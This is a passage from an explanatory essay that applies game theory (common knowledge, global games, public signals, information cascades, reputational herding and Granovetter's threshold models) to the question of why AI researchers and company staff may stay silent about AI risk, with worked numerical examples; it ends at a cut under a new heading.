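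Rubinstein's players are certain through many levels, but at the next level their confidence falls below what they need. With the two separate emails, players are never quite certain, but they are highly confident at every level.

The private email to Ana, the confused student, might have had most of the effect of an announcement if a line at the top had said that all thirty students had been sent the same message. Chwe similarly distinguishes copying people into an email openly from copying them blind, which hides the list of recipients. So if an alarm for AI works through shared expectations, it doesn't have to be a single dramatic event that everyone watches together.

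The approximation can fail, though, when people have even small doubts about what others have seen. Kajii and Morris describe two people who each observe a number, and the two numbers never differ by more than a tiny amount. If the numbers were always identical, any fact about them would be common *p*-belief whenever it was true. With even a tiny difference, some of those facts never become common *p*-belief at any level above one half. The confidence people need also depends on what they stand to lose. If Maya stood to lose 96 instead of 6 by speaking alone, she would have to be 96% sure that Tom would speak too.

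### Why ceremonies and broadcasts might matter

Chwe uses this theory to explain public rituals. His first example is two co-workers separated on a crowded bus. A mutual acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. One may see the other look up but stay on because she isn't sure the other saw her. If they make eye contact, they both get off.

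Chwe argues that supporting a ruler is often a similar problem, because each person is more willing to obey if others obey. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had explained royal tours by the symbolism in them, such as the townsmen dressed as virtues who greeted Elizabeth I. Chwe thinks this explanation neglects the crowds. Onlookers see the monarch, see everyone else looking, and know that people further along the route will see the same thing. He explains repetition in ritual language similarly, since a listener who hears a phrase many times can be more confident that others have heard it too.

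The theory also applies to people who want to keep a grievance from becoming public. In 1977 the Egyptian president Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread, and major riots followed. Later the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Chwe writes that a buyer might notice the change but would not know how many others had.

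Most of these interpretations have rivals. A slightly smaller loaf is also easier for each buyer to overlook, and a royal tour with a bigger audience impresses more people even if none of them thinks about the others. To separate the effect of publicity from that of reach, one needs to compare audiences of equal size that receive the same message but differ in whether they know that others have received it. Chwe's example from the 1996 presidential campaign comes closer to this. Callers working for Bob Dole telephoned more than ten thousand Iowans to attack a rival's tax plan, and a spokesperson said that the calls merely mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Chwe points out that the people who got calls had little idea who else had, whereas viewers of a commercial know that others are watching. But he doesn't show that this difference affected anyone's vote. His data on television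 advertising provide a more systematic test.

Chwe also describes pluralistic ignorance as, in a sense, the absence of common knowledge, but the two problems need different remedies. In a 1972 survey he cites, 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% thought that most white people in their area did. Telling each person the true figure privately could correct that mistake without creating common knowledge.

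The most recent full statement of the view is the psychologist Steven Pinker's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), which applies common knowledge to money, politics and everyday relationships. His summary of the book, *From Game Theory to Gossip*, begins with the boy who says that the emperor has no clothes. The onlookers could already see this, but once he says it aloud, their deference turns to ridicule. Pinker thinks people register common knowledge as a simple sense that something is public or self-evident. He also uses common knowledge to explain why dictators fear demonstrations, where protesters can see one another and see that the others see them.

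Pinker's claim that common knowledge is necessary for coordination is stronger than the theory supports. Two separated people do need common knowledge to be certain of meeting, but Maya needs only a 60% chance that they will.

He also argues that people often deliberately avoid common knowledge because it would upset a relationship they want to keep. If someone makes a sexual proposition by innuendo, both people can stay friends after a refusal, even though both understood it. This suggests another reason why people at an AI company might keep quiet. A manager and an engineer may each suspect that the other thinks a project is unsafe, and prefer to leave it unsaid because saying it would force them to do something about it. They might then not welcome an alarm, even though it was supposed to free them to act.

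### Which responses to AI depend on other people

The theory applies only where a person's reason to act grows with the number of others who act. In a variation on the bus example, the person shouting from the pavement is one co-worker's boyfriend, and she will get off regardless of what her colleague does. The colleague, who wants only her company, needs to know that she heard the shout, but he doesn't need to know whether she knows that he heard it.

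Signing an open letter often has the structure of Maya's problem. An employer can punish one signatory more easily than five hundred, and a letter with five hundred names is harder to ignore. But if the organisers promise to publish the names only once five hundred people have signed, and people trust them to keep the list secret until then, signing early carries almost no risk. A worried employee can then sign even if she has little confidence that her colleagues will.

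Pausing a project is harder to classify. Suppose the rows and columns of the table are two companies deciding whether to pause. With the original payoffs, each wants to pause if the other does. But suppose a company that continues while its rival pauses gains 6 from its lead. Continuing is now better whatever the rival does, since 6 is more than 4 and 0 is more than −6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and making everyone's worry common knowledge does not solve it. The companies would need something that changed the payoffs, such as a law with penalties. Chwe adds that getting people to help enforce penalties is usually itself a coordination problem.

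Companies may also misjudge which game they are in. Two companies might each be willing to pause if the other did, but believe the other would race ahead. A public statement could help correct this, but a company that intended to race ahead would have reason to make the same statement, so its rival would want a way to verify it.

Changing one's own research topic can be worthwhile without anyone else's help. A researcher who thinks that a safety problem is important and that she can make progress on it has a reason to start right away, and she mainly needs evidence about the problem. Other people still matter if reviewers and funders treat the subject as eccentric, but then she needs their approval more than their participation, as in the earlier rule about embarrassment.

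Some people have less reason to act when more others do. Chwe's example is someone who wants to go to the beach only when it isn't crowded. Similarly, a researcher who would work on AI safety because hardly anyone else does may reasonably choose another subject if she learns that hundreds of colleagues share her concern and are already working on it. If they share her concern but aren't working on it, learning of their concern could mislead her into leaving the work to them.

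## Theory: why public signals can count for more than their accuracy warrants

Maya and Tom both knew what would happen if they spoke up together. Employees at a real company would have to guess how much opposition it takes to stop a launch, each from slightly different evidence. Game theorists have worked out what people should do in this situation, and their answer helps show how much a public alarm could add to what people already know privately.

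### A protest when nobody knows how many people it needs

In a global game, the payoffs depend on a state of the world that each player observes with her own small error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two actions, vanishingly small errors leave only one equilibrium, the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game like Maya and Tom's, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Maya needs to be more than 60% sure that Tom will speak before she does, so if each of them were slightly unsure of the payoffs, both would stay silent.

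*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) describes a version with many players, which economists have applied to bank runs, currency crises and revolutions. It also fits a staff protest. Suppose each employee at a large company decides whether to object publicly to a launch. If she objects, she loses *c*, which is between 0 and 1. The protest succeeds if the share of staff who object is at least θ, and each objector then gains 1. An objector therefore ends up with 1 − *c* if the protest succeeds and −*c* if it fails, while someone who keeps quiet gets 0. Objecting is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least *c*, so *c* is the threshold here, as 60% was for Maya.

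Here θ stands for the managers' resolve. It is lower when the evidence about the product is worse, because the managers can then ignore fewer objectors. If everyone knew that θ was 0.5, or any other value above 0 and up to 1, there would be two equilibria, one where everybody objects and one where nobody does. Only objectors gain from success in this model, so it leaves out people who keep quiet in the hope that others will object.

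Now suppose that each employee sees only a private signal, equal to θ plus her own error, and that before seeing it she thought every value of θ equally likely. Suppose also that employees object if their signal is at or below some cutoff *x*\*. Fewer people object when θ is higher, so the protest succeeds only up to some critical value θ\*. Two conditions determine θ\*.

1. When θ is exactly θ\*, the protest only just succeeds, so the share of staff who object is θ\*. These are the people whose error is at most *x*\* − θ\*. The chance that any one person's error is that small is therefore θ\*.
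2. An employee whose signal is exactly *x*\* is indifferent between objecting and keeping quiet, so she must put the chance of success at *c*. The protest succeeds if θ is at most θ\*, which means that her own error is at least *x*\* − θ\*. By step 1, the chance of this is 1 − θ\*.

So 1 − θ\* = *c*, or θ\* = 1 − *c*. In the lecture notes *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, Angeletos (2004) derives the same cutoff for normally distributed errors. The cutoff does not depend on the size of the errors. If *c* is 0.6, the protest succeeds when it needs 40% of the staff or fewer.

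There is no other equilibrium. An employee with a very low signal thinks the managers will give in to practically anyone, so she will object whatever she expects her colleagues to do. People with slightly higher signals can count on employees like her, so they object too, which makes objecting safe for people with signals a little higher still. In the same way, employees with very high signals think no protest could succeed and stay silent, which leads people with slightly lower signals to stay silent too. The two chains of reasoning meet at *x*\*. The extreme cases can be very unlikely and still determine what everyone does, just as the possibility of a clean test in the electronic mail game kept both players silent even after a hundred messages.

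Employees don't need to follow all this reasoning, because *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) offers a shortcut. An employee at the cutoff can't tell whether her signal is higher or lower than most people's, so she should treat every turnout between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ, and objecting is worthwhile if this is at least *c*. When the errors are small, anyone who estimates θ from her own signal and applies this rule will make the same choice as someone who follows the full reasoning.

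Private doubt can therefore stop a protest that everyone would have gained from. If *c* is 0.6 and θ is 0.5, the protest fails, though it could have succeeded if θ had been common knowledge. But common knowledge can also allow a protest to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. If *c* is still 0.6 but θ is 0.3, the protest succeeds when people have only private signals. If θ were common knowledge, they could all stay silent because each expected the others to.

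### Why people lean on what everyone has seen

Objecting to a launch is a yes-or-no choice, but a researcher who gives an interview about AI can sound anywhere from relaxed to terrified. She may want both to be right and to sound like her colleagues. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed this mix of motives with financial markets in mind. They built on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

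Let θ now be the true danger from AI on some scale. Each researcher chooses how much danger to express. If *r* is the weight she puts on matching her colleagues, her best choice is

(1 − *r*) × (her estimate of θ) + *r* × (her estimate of what colleagues will say on average)

A person has a private signal *x* and has also read a public report *y*, which she knows everyone else has read. The public report has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the signal's error. If she cared only about the truth, she would give the report a weight of α/(α + β).

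To find what the others do, suppose that they all put weight *k* on their private signals and 1 − *k* on the report. In a large group the private errors cancel out, so the average statement is *k*θ + (1 − *k*)*y*. Putting this into the researcher's best choice gives

(1 − *r* + *rk*) × (her estimate of θ) + *r*(1 − *k*)*y*

Her private signal has a share of β/(α + β) in her estimate of θ. In equilibrium she must weight her private signal just as everyone else weights theirs, so

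*k* = (1 − *r* + *rk*) × β/(α + β)

Solving for *k* gives β(1 − *r*)/(α + β(1 − *r*)), which leaves the public report with a weight of

α/(α + β(1 − *r*))

Suppose the report is half as precise as a private signal, so that α = 0.5 and β = 1, and that *r* is 0.9. A researcher then gives the report a weight of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Someone who cared only about the truth would give it 0.33. If the report puts the danger at 2 and the researcher's own evidence puts it at 8, she believes the danger is 6 but says it is 3.

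Everyone in this example is rational. The researcher leans on the report because she can use it to learn about her colleagues' beliefs as well as about AI. She believes the danger is 6, so she guesses that her colleagues' private evidence also averages 6. But she knows that each of them has combined that evidence with the report, so she expects the average colleague to believe about 4.7. She expects him to think that others believe about 3.8, and the figure falls towards the report's 2 with each further step. Morris and Shin show that a person's expectations always move closer to the public signal as she considers more layers of belief about belief.

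People can therefore misjudge one another without anyone hiding anything. If the true danger and the average private signal are both 8, the average researcher estimates the danger at 6 but thinks her colleagues estimate it at only 4.7. A survey that asked both of Prentice and Miller's questions would find a gap that looked like pluralistic ignorance. The cause would be a public report that was too reassuring. If the report had been too alarming, researchers would overestimate their colleagues' concern.

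In yes-or-no games, a public signal can matter even when it hardly changes anyone's own estimate. In an example in *Global Games*, investing pays θ minus the share of other players who stay out. Without a public signal, people invest if they estimate that θ is above 0.5. Morris and Shin add a public signal that θ is one third, and let the public and private signals both become extremely precise, the private ones far more so. People then ignore the public signal when they estimate θ, but each still expects the others to have seen slightly worse news than she has. By the paper's formula, they invest only if they estimate that θ is above about 0.57 (the paper prints 0.7, which doesn't follow from the formula).

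So a well-informed AI researcher might learn almost nothing from a widely reported incident and still become more willing to speak, because of how she expects it to affect everyone else. This is close to what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does. But the public signal in the example does contain plenty of information, although it is much less precise than what people already know.

### When an alarm with no information can work

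In the interview example, an uninformative report would have a precision of 0, so the formula would give it a weight of 0, however much the researchers cared about matching one another. Suppose they all began by repeating the report. With *r* at 0.9, each would then do better to put a weight of 0.9 on the report and 0.1 on her own evidence, because she also cares a little about the truth. Once everyone did that, the best weight on the report would fall to 0.81, then to 0.73, and so on towards 0.

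In this model, then, common knowledge amplifies evidence but can't replace it. When *r* is 0.9, people treat a public signal as if it were ten times as precise as it is, but a signal that carries no information still has no effect. Under the earlier rule for leaving a room, an alarm could work without evidence because the rule took the chance of approval, *q*, as given. It didn't explain why an uninformative alarm would make people more approving.

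An uninformative signal can change what people do if more than one outcome would sustain itself, as in Maya and Tom's original game. Suppose the office screen shows a coin toss before the meeting, and each expects the other to speak on heads and keep quiet on tails. Each then does best by following the coin, so their expectations come true even though the coin has nothing to do with the product. Economists call such signals sunspots. Morris and Shin recount that William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the nineteenth century, thought actual sunspots affected an agricultural economy.

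Ignoring the coin would also be an equilibrium, so Maya and Tom need some reason to expect each other to follow it, such as an agreement or a drill.

In the protest with only private signals, the coin has no effect, because every step of the reasoning that leads to the cutoff holds whichever way it lands. The coin can matter only if employees already share enough public information about θ. Angeletos and colleagues show that if people start with common information of precision α, there is a single equilibrium whenever β is at least α²/2π. If β is 1, several equilibria become possible once α exceeds about 2.5. An empty alarm can therefore work only after other public information has brought people's views fairly close together.

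People may create some of that public information themselves. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* gives the example of market prices, which reflect what traders know privately. Better private information also makes prices more accurate, so there can again be several equilibria where the simple model would have predicted one. A visible count of how many staff had signed a letter might have a similar effect.

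A failed protest is also public information. If a protest would have succeeded at any θ up to 0.4, everyone knows after it fails that θ is above 0.4. Angeletos and colleagues find that after a failure there is always an equilibrium in which nobody tries again. Another attempt becomes possible only if people learn enough to outweigh the bad news, and even then it may not happen. In an extension of the model, public news can make an attempt possible when it wasn't before. So if an alarm over AI got people to speak up and nothing changed, the next alarm could be less effective, even if everyone still thought the danger was real.

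The permission account holds only if silence and candour can each sustain themselves. This could be true of embarrassment, if a worried researcher looks foolish when she alone speaks up but ordinary when most of her colleagues do too. An arbitrary event could then switch a laboratory from silence to candour, provided that people expected one another to treat it as the cue. If researchers instead differ widely in what they privately know and share little public information, they will need an informative alarm.

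### When everyone follows the same mistake

Everyone shares the error in a public signal, so it doesn't cancel out across a group as private errors tend to. In the interview example, the researchers' private evidence averages 8, the true value, but their average statement is 3. It would have been 6 if they had cared only about the truth.

Morris and Shin call public information a "double-edged instrument" for this reason. They mention flawed British earnings figures, which some people blamed for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. They also point out that people who will follow the public signal anyway have less reason to spend money or effort gathering their own evidence.

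To measure the harm, they take the average squared distance between what people do and the truth, which is

(α + β(1 − *r*)²)/(α + β(1 − *r*))²

With α = 0.5, β = 1 and *r* = 0.9, this is about 1.42. Without the public report it would be 1, so publishing the report makes researchers' statements less accurate overall.

Svensson (2006), replying to Morris and Shin in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that such harm would be rare. He used their model, in which making an existing public signal slightly more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). Having a public signal is worse than having none only if α/β is below 2*r* − 1. The table gives both limits for several values of *r*.

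| Weight on matching others, *r* | A little more precision does harm if α/β is below | The signal is worse than none if α/β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The first limit is never higher than one eighth, so extra precision does harm only if the variance of the public signal's error is more than eight times that of the private signal's. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster does. The second limit is always below one, so a public signal as precise as a private one is better than no public signal. He also thought that comparison rather artificial, because nobody can get rid of all public information.

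The example with the report has a ratio of 0.5, which falls between the two limits. Researchers would speak more accurately if the report had never appeared, but now that it exists, improving it would help.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, their reply to his comment. They noted that the second limit can still be high when *r* is close to 1, and that whether a given signal is precise enough is then an empirical question.

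For AI, the answer probably depends on the audience. Staff at a developer may have seen test results that no outsider has, so a press report could easily be much less precise than what they know. Most politicians and most of the public have little private evidence about AI, so α/β is large for them and even a mediocre public report should improve their judgement. Svensson's argument about central banks' resources doesn't obviously apply to whoever would sound an alarm about AI.

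Morris and colleagues also pointed out that the original model assumes people's private errors are independent, whereas a mistaken conventional wisdom would put the same mistake in everyone's private evidence. In their example, a central bank has two sources, one of which contains this shared mistake. It can publish its best estimate from both sources or publish the clean source alone. The best estimate is itself more accurate, but for one plausible set of values, with *r* at 0.5, people who receive it end up with an average squared error of 0.39, against 0.35 if they receive only the clean source. Svensson replied that a more sensible benchmark would give the shared mistake half as much influence on the bank's source, and the best estimate then does better.

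If the example carries over, an alarm based on a fresh test of an AI system might be more useful than one based on a summary of what researchers already think, even if the summary were somewhat more accurate. A summary could repeat mistakes that the researchers reading it already share.

These calculations all assume that society gains nothing when people match one another, because in Morris and Shin's model each person's gain from guessing what others will do is someone else's loss. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that models with other measures of welfare lead to different conclusions. A joint pause by several companies might be worth something only if they all took part. A public signal that brought them together could then be worth having even if it made each company's estimate of the danger a little less accurate.

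## Theory: how imitation and reputation can keep experts silent

In the protest and interview examples, everybody acted at the same moment. Researchers more often learn where others stand before taking a position, so who speaks first matters a great deal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that a whole population can end up copying its first few members even if nobody cares about fitting in. In such an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same conclusion.

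### A cascade, one person at a time

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to treat a danger from AI as serious. Each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, then studies the question alone and reaches a private verdict that has a 70% chance of being right. Each hears the earlier decisions but not the verdicts behind them. The researchers want only to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

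1. Nadia goes first and has only her own verdict, so she follows it.
2. Owen can tell from Nadia's decision what her verdict was. If his verdict agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Priya goes third. If Nadia and Owen disagreed, their verdicts cancel out and she follows her own, as Nadia did. If they agreed, she copies them whatever her own verdict.

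Suppose Nadia and Owen both dismissed the danger, but Priya's own verdict is that it is real. If the danger is real, Nadia's verdict was wrong (probability 0.3), and Owen either reached a wrong verdict too (0.3) or reached the right one and lost the toss (0.35). The chance of two dismissals is then 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. If there is no danger, the same reasoning gives 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. Combining these with her own verdict, Priya puts the chance of danger at 43%, so she copies them, although alone she would have put it at 70%.

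So Priya dismisses the danger. The fourth researcher knows that she would have done so in any case, and therefore learns nothing from her decision. That researcher faces the same choice she did and copies the others, as does everyone afterward.

If each verdict is right with probability *p*, then after two people a correct cascade has formed with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2, a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, and none with probability *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.7, these probabilities are 0.595, 0.195 and 0.21. If no cascade has formed, the process restarts with the next two people, so about a quarter of all cascades are wrong (0.195 out of 0.79). Hundreds of researchers in a cascade therefore do only slightly better than one researcher working alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote among nine independent verdicts would be right about 90% of the time.

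Banerjee illustrates how imitation can waste information with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. They all start out thinking restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine of them then get private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels the first's, so she falls back on the initial odds and picks A. Everyone else does the same. If she had followed her own information, the third person would have chosen B, and so would the rest. Banerjee concludes that people might all agree beforehand to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

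A cascade is also easy to break. After two dismissals, a public report of danger that was right only about 57% of the time would be enough to make Priya follow her own verdict again. The same report would be enough even if a thousand more people had joined the cascade, because they added no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on punishing dissenters, by contrast, gets harder to break as more people conform.

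The model relies on people making crude choices, such as Nadia's choice between taking the danger seriously and dismissing it. If each researcher instead announced a probability, others could work out the private verdict behind it and the evidence would keep accumulating. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) explains that a share price that adjusts after every trade prevents a cascade in a similar way. But a cascade can still form if traders don't know how well informed the others are, because badly informed traders may then copy one another, believing they are copying experts.

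### Being wrong in company

Unlike Nadia, Owen and Priya, who cared only about the truth, the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) care about their reputations in the job market. Scharfstein and Stein found that such managers can rationally mimic other managers and ignore substantial information of their own. This is reputational herding, in which people copy others because being wrong alone damages their reputations more than being wrong together.

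In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and neither the managers nor their employers know which are which. Able managers all receive the same informative signal, while the rest receive noise. Suppose two AI experts are in this position. Each has a 50% chance of being able, and the signal that able experts share is right 80% of the time. If employers assume that both experts say what they think, and later find out who was right, they will assign these probabilities to the second expert being able.

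| | She turns out right | She turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She agreed with the first expert** | 65% | 46% |
| **She disagreed with the first expert** | 53% | 13% |

Disagreeing with another expert hurts an expert's reputation whether she turns out to be right or wrong, because two able experts would have received the same signal. Being wrong barely hurts her if the other expert is wrong too, since two able experts can receive the same misleading signal. She even gains less from being right alone than from being right along with the other expert.

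Suppose her own signal contradicts what the first expert said. She thinks she and the first expert are equally likely to be right, so if she speaks honestly, employers will on average estimate a 33% chance that she is able. If she agrees with the first expert, they will estimate about 56%. Employers who realise that she would have agreed whatever her signal learn nothing from her agreement and leave their estimate at 50%, which is still higher than 33%.

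With AI, nobody may find out who was right until long after those involved have retired. Employers who see only whether the experts agreed, and who assume a researcher was honest, would still put the chance that she is able at 60% if she agreed with the others and 33% if she didn't. Dissent can therefore damage her reputation even if no event ever proves her wrong.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to receive similar signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that in the symmetric version of the model this is true only when both outcomes start out equally likely. If one outcome looks more likely from the start, an expert who wants to look able may back it against her own evidence, because it is more likely to make her look right. Similar signals among able people strengthen this effect.

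They also found that people herd less when they know how able they are. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares stock analysts who won awards with runners-up of similar ability. Its results are consistent with the idea that a high reputation makes people herd less, partly because it protects them if they are wrong. If AI research works the same way, eminent researchers should be the first to voice unpopular worries, and their junior colleagues may stay silent for years afterwards.

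### What would end each kind of silence

A cascade, reputational herding and pluralistic ignorance can look identical from the outside, because in each, a group of experts says there is nothing to worry about.

In a cascade, people who say there is no danger believe it. Priya judged on her own that the danger was real, but after seeing two colleagues dismiss it, she thinks there is probably no danger. Telling her that it is acceptable to be worried won't change her mind. New public evidence could, and so could learning what her colleagues concluded before they heard from one another.

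Under pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, people privately disagree, and revealing their views can be enough to end the silence, as it might have been for Ana and her confused classmates.

An expert who herds to protect her reputation disagrees in private, as in pluralistic ignorance, but she may know that her colleagues do too. She keeps quiet because she worries about how employers, funders or reviewers will judge her. She may need different incentives to speak up, such as a secure job or an employer who rewards good arguments for unpopular views.

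Researchers in a cascade of dismissal would all answer no to a yes-or-no survey question about whether the danger was probably real. If they were asked for a probability instead, those whose own verdict was danger would say 43%, like Priya, and the others would say about 12%. Publishing these probabilities would reveal the verdicts and could end the cascade. So a confidential survey that finds more concern than people express in public doesn't by itself show that they were hiding it.

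### Dismissals, hype, peer review and hiring

Suppose several famous researchers dismissed the risk from AI early on. Someone who assumes they studied it carefully has good reason to defer to them, even if they barely looked at it. In the cascade model, if the first person to speak is even slightly more accurate than the rest, everyone else copies her, starting with the second person. If she were slightly less accurate than the rest, the second person would use his own judgement, and those after him would be better off because they could learn from it. The early dismissals also matter to a researcher worried about her career, because they establish the opinion she would be departing from.

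Past hype could have a similar effect. Some researchers in the 1960s expected machines to match people within a generation, and failed forecasts like that are a fair reason to start out sceptical. If Nadia had begun by putting the chance of danger at 30% instead of 50%, a private verdict of danger would have brought her only to 50%. If she dismissed the danger, that alone would lead Owen to dismiss it too, whatever his own verdict. Hype also makes it riskier for an expert to give a warning, because colleagues may see them as another person prone to wild forecasts.

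Peer review can produce cascades only of rejections, because the process ends once a journal accepts the paper. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper. Since he can't judge its quality perfectly, he leans towards rejecting it too, and a third referee who hears of two rejections leans further. If papers on AI risk were rejected this way, later researchers would find few published and might conclude that the subject had little substance. Hiding earlier decisions from referees would prevent the cascade, but it would not help a referee who fears that the editor will think less of him for recommending an odd paper.

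Each member of a hiring committee might admire a candidate who works on AI risk but suspect the others don't take the subject seriously. A secret ballot before the discussion would correct that mistake. It would do much less if the members already knew they all liked the candidate but worried about how other departments or funders would see the appointment.

### What researchers have said about the cost

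Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His difficulty was loyalty to his employer, not ridicule from other scientists. A few weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Hinton and hundreds of others signed. In the introduction, the center acknowledged that experts could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also said the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many people took those risks seriously, which is very nearly what Yudkowsky thought an alarm would do.

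This testimony shows that some well-placed people thought there was an obstacle, but not how many researchers it silenced. The organisers of a statement also have their own reasons to believe that people need one.

By 2026, established figures could evidently discuss the subject at length in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Existential risk was among the most frequently discussed topics, and of 209 conclusions about it, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Across all topics, pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists did (an average of 5.85 against 5.47). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue more fully. That would be consistent with a remaining penalty for sounding worried, but the difference is small and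 has other possible explanations.

Most podcast guests, however, already have reputations. If reputation protects dissenters, dissent could have become much less risky for them while remaining almost as risky for a doctoral student looking for a first job.

### Experts who are simply unconvinced

Many silent experts may have looked at the arguments and found them weak. Bikhchandani and Sharma call it "spurious herding" when people act alike because they face similar problems with similar information, as when investors all sell shares after interest rates rise. AI researchers read many of the same papers and work with the same kinds of systems, so they could easily reach the same sceptical conclusion without copying anyone or hiding anything.

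Some researchers may also distrust abstract arguments about machines that don't exist yet. Such a researcher might write 10% in answer to a survey question about the chance of catastrophe without having had an estimate before she read it. Her silence outside the survey would then be sincere.

Koçak and colleagues give this explanation some support. They found that podcast guests on opposite sides of existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues also cite earlier work in which experts with opposing views barely converged after months of structured discussion. If fear of embarrassment had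 been the main reason they disagreed, that much discussion should have brought them closer.

But these people chose to take part in the debate, and the podcast study covers only the reasoning guests expressed, so neither source shows why other experts say nothing.

Bikhchandani and Sharma note that it is hard to tell why investors herd from records of what they bought, without data on what they expected. The same is true of records of which experts signed a letter or gave a talk. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to ask experts Prentice and Miller's two questions in confidence, ideally before they had heard what their colleagues thought. The researcher would also need to ask what evidence they based their own estimates on. If silent experts gave low estimates based on their own reading and judged their colleagues accurately, they would simply be unconvinced.

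The study of stock analysts also suggests a way to measure the role of reputation. One could compare AI researchers who narrowly won tenure or a major prize with those who narrowly missed it, asking both groups for confidential estimates before and after the decision. If the winners became more outspoken than the others while their estimates stayed the same, fear for their reputations had probably kept them quiet. If they had been quiet because they were unconvinced, winning would not have made them more outspoken.

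### Copying can also exaggerate concern

In these models, people can copy alarm as readily as calm. If Nadia and Owen had both taken the danger seriously, Priya would have done so too, even if she had judged for herself that there was none. Banerjee mentions academics who choose a topic because it is currently "hot", and AI risk could be such a topic. In a department or company where the leading figures are worried, a junior researcher who is not may keep quiet for the same reasons that a worried one would keep quiet where the leading figures are calm.

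High stakes make this more likely. Priya took the danger seriously only if it was more likely than not, but a much smaller chance of catastrophe may justify precautions. Under the earlier rule for leaving a room, someone sure of approval acts on any chance above 5%. If Nadia, Owen and Priya followed that rule and initially put the chance of danger at 50%, all three would take precautions even if each had privately concluded that there was no danger. This could be sensible, but an observer who counted the worried researchers would learn nothing about what any of them had found.

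## Theory and history: how hidden concern can surface suddenly

Nadia, Owen and Priya differed only in the evidence they had. Colleagues also differ in how many others must act before they will, and a small difference in that number can decide whether a whole group stays quiet. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

### One person in a hundred

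Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she will. At that point, she begins to gain more than she loses by joining in. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because joining a small strike is riskier for them.

His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

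If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but the riot ends there because nobody in the square will join a single rioter. The average threshold is only 0.01 higher. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and one deranged troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

*F*(*r*) is the share of people whose threshold is *r* or less. If a share *r* has acted so far, *F*(*r*) will have acted after the next step. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

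The same thing can happen with less artificial crowds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve centred on 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is 12, about four people end up rioting. If it is 13, nearly everyone does. Granovetter puts the jump from six rioters to nearly 100 at about 12.2. The average threshold stays at 25, but a wider spread includes more people who will riot when few others have.

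The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99, about half of them will have one rioter or none. Most of these crowds have nobody with a threshold of 0, and the rest have one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1. Similarly, two AI companies that hire from the same pool of researchers could end up with very different amounts of open dissent.

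A cascade that depends on each person acting in turn is also fragile. When Granovetter's group simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to their friends than to strangers, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually produced a single rioter instead of 100. One person's example can lead a whole group to act, but this probably seldom happens in real groups.

We also can't infer what people believe from their thresholds. Granovetter cites interviews by the sociologist David Matza with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it was right to break the law and didn't particularly want to. None of them could admit this without losing status, so they broke it together. Conversely, people may hold back when others hide what they have done. In a village where women conceal that they use contraception, enough women may already be using it to persuade another to start, but she waits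 because she doesn't know about them.

### Private views and public ones

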